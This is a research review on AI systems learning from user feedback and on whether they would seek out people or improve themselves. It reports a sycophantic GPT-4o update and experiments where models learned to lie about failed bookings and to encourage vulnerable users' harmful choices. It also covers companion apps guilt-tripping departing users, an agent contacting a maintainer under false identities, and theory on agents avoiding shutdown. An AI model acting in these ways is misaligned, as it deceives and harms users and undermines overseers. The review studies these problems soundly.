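In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's fullest account of the episode is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, follows the company's rules for model behaviour, and is liked by users. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, adjustments to how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting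 sycophancy.

A reward signal can lose influence when another signal gets more weight, even if its own scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.54. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

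OpenAI missed the problem in its tests before release. The model generally did well on standard tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and released it largely because of their reaction. That trial partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so we would expect a model trained to earn thumbs-up to do well in it.

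OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

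The episode shows that a model can please its users, pass a company's tests and still be worse. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward caused the flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once and says only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar problem in earlier research on preference training, where most of the evidence is observational and often can't separate the effect of a biased reward from that of the training algorithm. Still, the reward could plausibly be biased, because Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people are more likely to prefer a response if it matches their own views.

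### Learning which users to please

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an approval reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, already safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

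In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model told them about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to question whether they should travel at all. A thumbs-up is therefore an unsafe test, in the terms of Goldreich and colleagues, of whether the booking was made.

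In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to do this within a few rounds. Real people in therapy would often prefer good advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded good advice while as few as 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving the others good advice.

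The reward favours this behaviour even when susceptible users are rare. If 2 out of 100 users are susceptible, giving everybody good advice would earn 98 thumbs-up and giving everybody encouragement would earn 2. A model that can identify the susceptible users from what they have written can earn all 100. In the main experiment, these users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target them when the descriptions left this out.

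Standard tests would have missed most of this. Williams and colleagues ran published tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their models and often found no change, even when every user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users had done so, the scores were the same as before training.

To reduce the harmful replies, the researchers mixed ordinary safety training into each round. The replies hardly decreased, even when safety training made up three quarters of the data, although the model did better on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings, which users would have discovered, but more often talked users out of booking, which the filter tended to overlook.

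When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so we can learn little from it about what the model was trying to do.

The experiment's main weakness is that its designers decided what the users would reward, and they concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. We therefore can't use it to estimate how often real chatbots learn to manipulate people. But the 2% result shows that the problem can arise even when most users don't react badly. A paid rater is harder to exploit in this way than a user, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater.

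### When people say goodbye

A system rewarded for engagement can gain the most reward when a user tries to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user in a short conversation before each goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

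| App | Manipulative replies to goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. These companies earn more if people stay longer, but the replies don't show that the bots wanted company. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training for engagement, developers' instructions or some side effect of training. A bot that plays a possessive girlfriend may say "don't go" because somebody wrote the character that way or the novels in its training data contain many such lines. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published its method of rewarding engagement two years earlier. Its system may have changed in the meantime. Flourish's makers designed it for wellbeing, and its result shows that a companion app can avoid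 such replies altogether.

The researchers also tested how these replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After a polite farewell, they stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the bot instead said it had one more thing to tell them before they went, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other kinds of manipulative reply also kept people longer than the polite one.

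Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the people said again that they wanted to leave. A reward that counts messages would treat "I said I'm leaving" as a success. So if a learner happened to produce a clingy reply, an engagement reward would make it more likely to produce another, even if the learner had no wish for company.

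### What users say next

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, people often say what was wrong with it, and this kind of feedback has produced better results.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) tested it on live conversations with people. In the paper's reference game, a person and a model both saw ten abstract shapes, and the person had to describe three to five of them so that the model would select exactly those. The person could spread the descriptions over several messages, which naturally included remarks such as "good" or "try again". After each round of games, a copy of the original model read the transcripts and judged from these remarks whether each selection had been right. The researchers then trained the playing model on the selections that had apparently pleased the person.

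Over six rounds, the share of games the model won rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of people. To check whether people had become better at the game, the researchers brought back the starting model at the end. It won 33%, so the improvement came from the feedback. Before the first round, though, the model had already been pretrained and had learned from 25 games between people.

The model learned better from its successes alone than from successes and failures together. A "no" rules out only one of many possible selections, as it did for Turing's pupil. The model learned to understand descriptions but not to give them, and Chen and colleagues expect that it got no better at anything outside the game and probably got worse at some things.

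Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, used more varied conversations in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. They started with a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of their messages, users tried to get a better answer by correcting, clarifying or giving other feedback, and in only 1.25% they expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, users were trying to get a better answer in 83% of their messages. Rewarding long conversations would therefore have rewarded many in which users were struggling to get a good answer.

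In one method, a model read the user's complaint, rewrote the faulty reply, and learned to prefer the new version. For example, if a user asked for more statistics, the new version would include them. In another, a reward model chose between possible replies using a summary of what that user had liked in the past. Ten people compared the resulting models with the original, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They preferred the model trained on rewritten replies 72.6% of the time and the one trained with the reward model 74.0% of the time.

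Only part of this gain came from users' complaints. An automated judge compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5% of these comparisons, the model trained on rewrites won 52.0%, and a model trained on new replies written without access to the user's complaint won 46.3%. On this measure, the complaints account for less than a third of the improvement.

The complaints also needed careful selection. The rewriting method improved the model's results by around 20 percentage points with a filter that removed low-quality conversations and rewrites, but by only about 3 without it. The filter relied on reward models, so most of the benefit depended on already having a good way to judge which replies were better. Training on data from 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount from 10, which fits the idea that varied partners discourage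 habits that suit only a few of them.

In a separate test, simulated users told the model which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, without correcting it. Training on the model's rewrites raised its average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The gain was modest, but it extended to science questions even though the practice conversations were all about mathematics.

*WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model built from the same kind of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, only 1% were positive. Some users also complained when a chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request, so a model trained to treat every complaint as a sign of a bad answer would learn to comply with such requests.

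*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the content of a user's complaint to train a model. Suppose a user asks for a vegan cake recipe, gets one with eggs, and writes "no eggs, please". The model compares its original reply with what it would have said if it had already seen that message, and training moves it towards the second. It can then learn that the problem was the eggs and not the flour, which it couldn't learn from a thumbs-down alone. The model can make this comparison only because it already understands the complaint, so the method wouldn't help a learner that knew no English.

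### Waiting for the result

An obvious remedy for flattery is to ask people for their rating later. The man with the washing machine might like the charming reply in the evening, but he won't like it the next morning. But the delay slows learning and allows more mistakes in the meantime.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes that, before rating a piece of advice, raters see a simulation of what would happen to somebody who followed it. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings produced more useful advice than training on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. The results of a career change, for example, are much harder to simulate than a full drum of water.

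Delaying a reward also can't fix it if it measures the wrong thing. Chai's researchers checked who was still using the app after thirty days, but this still measured engagement. Someone may return every day for a month because the chatbot helps them, or because it makes them feel guilty when they leave.

Rewards from users can therefore improve some communication skills, such as working out which shape somebody means or what was wrong with the last answer. They also give a system a goal when it talks, but that goal is whatever the reward measures. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to get a thumbs-up whether or not the user got a ticket. It would have had a reason to get the ticket only if the reward had depended on it. All of these rewards score replies to people who are already talking to the system, so they can't show whether it would seek out someone to talk to.

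## Would the system seek out people?

A chatbot normally runs only when somebody writes to it, so it can't seek out a conversation. But a household robot that could knock on any door might go to a woman in the house because she presses its reward button, has information it needs, or keeps the key to the soap cupboard.

Each of these motives to seek out people can end. The robot needs someone to press the button only as long as it can't be pressed without a person. If the robot needs to know whether the children are baking on Saturday, it has no further reason to seek out their mother once she has told it. Even a robot that knows everything about the household needs the person who has the key, but only until it has a key of its own.

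The four views predict different motives. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis allows for all three motives, and the environment determines which operate. Juba and Sudan's theory requires talking to bring some gain, so it covers two of them, the information and the key. Defenders of pretraining don't need to assume any motive, because a model trained on text in which people ask questions will also produce questions. Those who think a learner needs a built-in interest in people would reward contact itself.

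The button is a weaker motive for today's models than it might seem. Developers turn users' ratings into reward during training, but a finished model's parameters usually stay fixed while it talks to a user, and it receives no reward when she thanks it. If such a model seeks thanks, it must have acquired that habit or goal in training.

### Not knowing what someone wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) describes a game in which a robot has a reason to learn from a person even though nobody rewards it for learning. Such games are also called assistance games (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*).

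The game has two players, a human and a robot. It begins with a random draw of the state of the world, s, and of a parameter θ that determines what the human wants. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. Both players then act at every step, and both receive the same reward:

reward = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ is the robot's. The robot does best by giving the human what she wants, so it has to find out what that is. It might ask her what a button on the coffee machine does, or try making coffee while she watches. If she wants coffee, the robot aims for her to have some but doesn't come to want coffee for itself.

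In this game, a button press would be only evidence about θ, not the reward itself, so the robot would gain nothing by flattering someone into pressing the button. The game guarantees this by definition, but it is much harder to achieve in a real machine, which has to be trained on something its designers can measure.

The human also has a reason to communicate. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, she makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot would then conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each,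 worth 50.

People can convey far more in words. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which a learner steered a robot towards coloured shapes without knowing their values. A teacher, who could see the values, sent messages after each round. The messages included praise or criticism, such as "good job", in 63% of rounds, and a description, such as "the light-blue squares are high valued", in 34%. A description like this applied to every light-blue square in later rounds too, while praise applied only to the round just played. Teachers gave more descriptions early on, when the learners knew least. The best of three artificial learners that inferred the values from such messages did nearly as well as the human learners.

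In an assistance game, the robot's reason to approach people depends on what it doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the person and the robot always have a best pair of strategies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. Past conversations matter only for what the robot learned from them. Once the robot is sure of θ, it has no reason to ask the person about θ again, although it might still need their help with something else.

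### The price of a question

Suppose the robot has to bring a guest either tea or coffee. The right drink pays 1 and the wrong one pays −1. Asking costs 0.2, because it interrupts the guest, and reveals the answer. If the robot's confidence in its best guess is p, its expected payoff from acting on the guess is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Asking always earns a reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the robot should ask when 2p − 1 is less than 0.8, that is, when its confidence p is below 0.9. Now suppose its maker adds an engagement reward of 0.3 for each question.

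| Confidence | Act on the guess | Ask | Ask, with engagement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

At 0.95 confidence, the original robot brings the drink, but the robot with the engagement reward asks. It would ask even if it were certain, because no guess can earn a reward above 1. It would also have a reason to keep asking after the guest had answered and it no longer needed the information, since each further question subtracts 0.2 from its reward and adds 0.3.

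The threshold also depends on how reliable the guest's answers are. If they are right only 95% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 and the robot should stop asking at a confidence of 0.85. Fickinger and colleagues consider robots that serve several people with different wishes. These people may have an incentive to mislead the robot about what they want, and it has less reason to consult them if it can't rely on their answers.

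The robot could also do nothing, for a reward of 0. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot in an assistance game that loses confidence will typically choose not to act. With a menu of ten drinks, its best guess might be more likely wrong than right, so guessing would have a negative expected reward. If asking also reduced its reward by more than 1, the robot would do best to stay in the kitchen.

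All of this assumes the robot's confidence is accurate. If it is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time, it will act without asking and earn 0.4 on average when it could have earned 0.8.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, tested whether language models can weigh questions in this way. One of their questions was how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The model could guess, ask, or give both answers, much as the robot could bring both drinks. Its reward was:

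reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the instructions give the model the two penalties, α and β. If asking raises expected accuracy by more than α, asking is better than guessing. Berant and colleagues ran conversations between Google's Gemma 2 9B and a simulated user, and repeatedly trained the model on the conversations with the highest reward. They compared it with two stronger Google models that were given the penalties but no special training. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model asked a question.

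| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |

The trained model asked less as the penalty for asking rose, and it adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty rose, which is inconsistent with weighing the penalty against the benefit of asking. Gemini 3 Flash did better without any training, so newer models may need less practice. However, the test allowed only one question per conversation, and the user was a model that always replied.

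### When the motive disappears

The information motive weakens as a system learns about people. Suppose 92% of guests want coffee. A robot that knows this and nothing else about a guest has a confidence of 0.92, so it will bring everyone coffee without asking. Its reward favors this, even though 8% of guests will get the wrong drink. A more capable robot might predict each guest's choice from the time of day and what they drank last week, and would ask less and make fewer mistakes. A more capable system could therefore be less inclined to talk to people, unless it also took on tasks it was less certain about.

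A system also doesn't need feedback from people if it can get it elsewhere. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists several rewards that don't require a known answer. One is majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and is rewarded for the answers that agree with the majority. This takes up nobody's time, but it will reinforce mistakes that the model makes consistently.

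An automatic check is more reliable. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on programming problems that the models set for themselves. A model might write a short program and an input, then try to predict the output. A computer ran the program and gave a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The model also earned a reward for setting useful problems:

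reward for a problem = 1 − share of attempts that solve it

The reward was 0 if the attempts all succeeded or all failed. A problem the model solved in two out of eight attempts earned 0.75, so the model did best by setting problems that were hard for it but not impossible. Two versions with 7 billion parameters improved their average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points, without anyone giving them problems or marking their answers during this training.

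This is good evidence that a pretrained system can keep learning without a partner. It doesn't show whether a system could learn a language without one, because the models had already read a great deal of human text. They did keep using language with nobody else to read it. Zhao and colleagues found that the models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their programs, apparently as notes for themselves.

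A system's motive to seek information from people should last longer if its goal depends on what particular people want than if it proves theorems or writes code to a fixed specification. A computer can check whether a program works, but it can't check whether a guest wants tea by computation alone. A system that only does pure mathematics might have no reason to talk to anybody.

### How often models ask

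Language models have often failed to ask questions even when they had something to learn. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when they simply had to answer, even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

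Su and Cardie suggest that training teaches models to hide their doubts, because raters reward answers that seem helpful. If so, training has in effect strongly discouraged models from asking questions. But the study didn't test this explanation, and it may overstate how well the models recognized ambiguity, since many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. The models also had instructions to answer the question directly, which would discourage most people from asking for clarification.

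Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *AM-Bench* on practical work such as setting permissions for a directory. They blurred or removed information about the goal, the context or the rules in 48 tasks. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked on these tasks in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and tools. In one harness, NullClaw, the models asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three. How often a model asks therefore depends heavily on the software around it, so asking is weak evidence of how much the model itself is drawn to people.

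The agents also tended not to ask when a question would have prevented a mistake. When the instructions left out the rules, agents completed 77.5% of runs and broke a rule in every completed run. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the agents' questions with full information would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing. A missing goal leaves an agent unsure what to do next, but a missing rule may not make it uncertain at all. Like the overconfident robot, the agent then acts because it doesn't know how likely it is to be wrong.

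Training can make models ask for clarification much more often. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) used financial questions, some of them ambiguous. For example, a question might ask for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table gave figures for both 2018 and 2019. Before reward training, a model with 7 billion parameters never asked which year the user meant. Afterwards, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers became considerably more accurate.

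Part of the reward in that experiment depended only on whether the model asked at the right time. The model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and lost 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Another part depended on how much the user's reply helped. A separate model with fixed parameters estimated the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the questioner earned more if the reply raised that probability. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for asking at the right time, the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous questions. The reward for getting a helpful reply was apparently too weak to teach it when to ask.

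Other rewards have produced similar gains. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards a question if it brings out information the assistant didn't already have. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that training a model to ask good questions raised its success in a set of service dialogues from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%.

More questions aren't always better, though. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from reports of software faults, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask questions that were relevant to the fix and that an ordinary user could answer. Asking for the text of the error message meets both conditions, but few users could describe the internal state of a cache. The coding agent fixed as many faults with this model's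 questions as with GPT-5's, although the small model asked 3.0 per report and GPT-5 asked 5.1. A system that talks to people only to get information should ask fewer questions as it improves.

In nearly all of these experiments, the user was simulated and the system already had an assigned task. These results show when a model will interrupt its work to ask a question, but not whether it would seek out a person when it had no work to do.

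### Agents without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) came closer to testing that. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. At the start of each run, he told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could save notes to a memory and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. Each run lasted ten cycles, and each cycle after the first started from the agent's final output in the previous one.

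| Model | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 0.7 |

The agents also spent their time differently depending on the model. GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves projects in every run. One o3 agent designed an algorithm based on how ants lay trails and worked on it for most of the run. Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in all three runs and treated the operator as a partner in the discussion. A Gemini agent asked the operator what it was for, then for examples of ideas it was exploring. No agent asked for more capabilities, so there was no sign that they approached the operator for resources.

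Eight messages in ten cycles may not show a desire for conversation, because the instructions told the agents that they could write to the operator, and there was little else to do besides making notes. There were also only three runs per model, and all six models are now more than a year old. The large differences between models are more informative. If agents naturally sought people out when they had nothing to do, o3 should have done so too, but it averaged less than one message per run.

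Developers have also tested which tasks and conversations their models choose. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks when offered a range of them, and to end abusive conversations in simulations where it could leave. In August 2025 the company gave the model a way to end persistently abusive conversations in its chat app. These tests can show which conversations a model will stay in or leave, but not whether it would start one, because the tester supplies both the tasks and the people.

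### Habit, means or company

A system that contacts people might do so out of a trained habit, as a means to another goal, or because it wants company. All three could produce the same message, so to tell them apart, one has to change the circumstances and see whether the contact continues. A habit may continue even after people's answers have become useless. If contact is a means, the system should stop when it finds an easier way to get what it needs. A system that wanted company would be willing to give up something else it values to spend time with someone who offered it no reward, information or resources.

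The experiments on questions can partly show whether a model asks out of habit or to earn more reward. Berant and colleagues' trained model asked less when the penalty for asking was higher, as expected if it was asking to earn reward. Li and colleagues' model still asked for clarification on about a quarter of the questions that were already clear, although doing so had reduced its reward in training. This looks more like a habit that had spread to cases where asking didn't help. But asking less when the penalty is high may also be a habit learned in training, without the model working out whether a question is worth asking.

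A system that needs something a person controls has a reason to seek that person out, but the need doesn't give it a reason to be honest with them. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent in one of its tests had contacted a real software maintainer under false identities because it needed his approval for its task.

No experiment described here offers good evidence of a wish for company. Szeider thinks his agents' behaviour most likely reflects their training on text written by people, who often write about wanting to talk. A model could reproduce that without wanting anything. Designers could build in a reward for contact, and the system might then give up other rewards to be near people, as if it wanted company. We couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it felt anything.

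Asking the models wouldn't help much either. Szeider had each of the six models rate the records of all the runs for signs of experience, on a scale from 1 for none to 10 for something like a human's. GPT-5 gave its own runs an average of 1.0, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same runs 7.3. A model's claim to enjoy our company may be better evidence of its training than of what it would do if nobody had told it that someone was there.

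## Would the system try to improve itself?

A household robot that misunderstands half of what people ask could improve in several ways. Its maker could collect its mistakes and retrain it. The robot could choose to practise, such as by asking the family to explain words. Or it could rewrite its own program or build a better robot to replace it. People call all of these self-improvement, but retraining doesn't require the robot to have a motive, because the training procedure changes its parameters regardless of its goals. Language models learned English this way. Motive matters only when a system itself chooses to learn, alter its own code or build a successor.

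### The instrumental argument

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) gave the standard argument that capable systems would try to improve themselves. A system with a goal chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal, and one possible action is to change its own software or hardware. A better algorithm helps with every later task, so an hour spent finding one may bring benefits for years. The system therefore has a reason to study itself and look for such changes. The argument applies whatever the system's goal is, whether playing chess or cleaning kitchens.

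A careless change could also alter the system's goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation or a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. He expects systems to examine themselves closely and write out their goals before they change anything. He also doubts that designers could stop systems from changing themselves. A system given a revulsion against changing its own code might build another agent to run the improved code instead.

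In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) reaches a similar conclusion with more reservations. He treats better thinking as an instrumental goal for many kinds of agent, meaning they seek it because it helps them reach another goal. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because most people have good reason to fill in a tax return but no drive to do it. A robot could likewise practise speech to get soap without enjoying study.

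Bostrom also explains why an agent might not try to improve itself. It may have reliable experts to ask, and knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store. It may also have little use for more intelligence, like the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. He thinks the case for improvement is strongest for an agent that has nearly unlimited aims and could become the first superintelligence and so shape the future.

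### When practice pays

In a simple example, a robot carries out 50% of spoken requests correctly. If it gives up ten requests to practise, it will carry out 80% of the rest. If N requests lie ahead, including the ten it would give up, the expected number of successes is:

without practice: 0.5 × N

with practice: 0.8 × (N − 10)

Practice gives more successes when 0.3 × N is greater than 8, so the robot needs at least 27 requests ahead of it.

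| Requests ahead | Successes without practice | Successes with practice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 27 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 72 |

A robot should practise if it will stay for years, but not if it is on loan for an afternoon. If practice had only an even chance of working, it would be worthwhile only if the robot had at least 44 requests ahead of it. If somebody in the house could interpret for the robot just as well and with no drawbacks, practice would never be worthwhile. A chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next would have no reason to practise for the next one.

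A short-sighted robot might not practise even with an endless supply of requests. Suppose it values each request at 90% of the one before. After ten requests, the remaining ones are together worth only 35% of what the full supply was worth at the start, and 80% of that is 28%, which is less than the 50% the robot could have straight away. It would have to value each request at more than about 95.4% of the one before to choose practice.

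Foresight could also help the kitchen robot that earned 95 points a day in silence, 94 with a dozen words and 97 with fluent speech. If it knew these figures and expected to spend 100 days at 94, it would lose 100 points while learning and then gain two a day, compared with staying silent, so learning would raise its total score if it had more than 150 days ahead. But it would have to know beforehand that fluent speech would raise its score, and a machine that has never encountered language has little reason to suspect this.

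### What the power theorems prove

These sums depend on the numbers chosen. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for something that holds for most goals. They work with a Markov decision process, a model in which the world is always in one of several states and each action leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. They define the power of a state s as:

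power(s) = (1 − γ) / γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward an agent could expect to collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A state has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

Suppose a robot is at a fork. The left path leads to a cupboard it can never leave, and the right path leads to a hall from which it can settle in either the kitchen or the garden. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the cupboard, the kitchen and the garden. The cupboard has the highest reward in two of them, so if the robot is rewarded only for where it ends up, going right is optimal in the other four.

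Turner and colleagues generalise this to choices where the long-run situations available through one option include a copy of those available through the other, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem requires a finite number of states and an optimal agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. They use it mainly to argue that such agents tend to avoid being switched off, because a machine that is off has only one future.

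The theorem covers learning only if we describe a new skill as part of the agent's situation, like a tool it has picked up. An optimal agent already makes the best possible choice in every state, so it can't gain anything by thinking better. Suppose we describe speech as such a tool, and it would let a robot settle into any of three jobs, while staying silent would allow only one. Learning to speak would then be optimal for three quarters of the arrangements of rewards. Losing ten requests while learning wouldn't matter, because they make no difference to an average over an endless future. Turner and colleagues point out that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than arbitrary ones. They expect their main conclusions to carry over to real systems but haven't proved it.

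Seeking power can also delay a system in reaching its goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The same figures apply to a building where a short corridor leads to two rooms, a long one leads to those two and a third, and each room has a random reward between 0 and 1. The best of three rooms is worth 3/4 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, but a patient robot should take the long corridor only when the third room is the best, which happens a third of the time. Similarly, learning a whole language would delay a robot that only ever needs soap.

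### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he probably won't try to earn it, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to improve itself.

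To test the idea more generally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we pick at random. Each complete way the world could go gets a number for how much Sia wants it, independent of the other numbers. Sia chooses between two acts, such as enhancing her mind and leaving it alone. Gallow proves that her desires are equally likely to favour either. Roughly, each set of desires that favours enhancement can be paired with an equally likely set that favours leaving her mind alone.

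Gallow finds that when Sia has three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. This may count against self-improvement, because she can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would choose. He also finds some bias towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later, but none towards improving her own mind.

Gallow's result is a good reason not to infer self-improvement from intelligence alone. We can conclude much less from it about a system whose goal we partly know. Random desires have no pattern. Sia might love a world where somebody washes the plates before the cups and hate one where the cups are washed first, without having any general wish for clean dishes that practice would serve. A robot trained to carry out requests probably has more orderly goals. Gallow mentions that training for a task might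 make an agent want to do it, but sets this possibility aside. If training does have that effect, the calculation about practice applies, and whether the robot would try to improve itself depends on how much work lies ahead and how much effort learning takes.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Salib (2024), a law professor, accepts in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that greater ability would be useful to an AI, but argues that the AI would have reason to fear the improved version. By "fear" he means only that it would act as if it were afraid. People worry about building a more capable AI because its goals might differ from theirs, and because almost any goal could give it a reason to protect itself and take resources. Salib argues that an AI would face the same danger if it built a more capable one.

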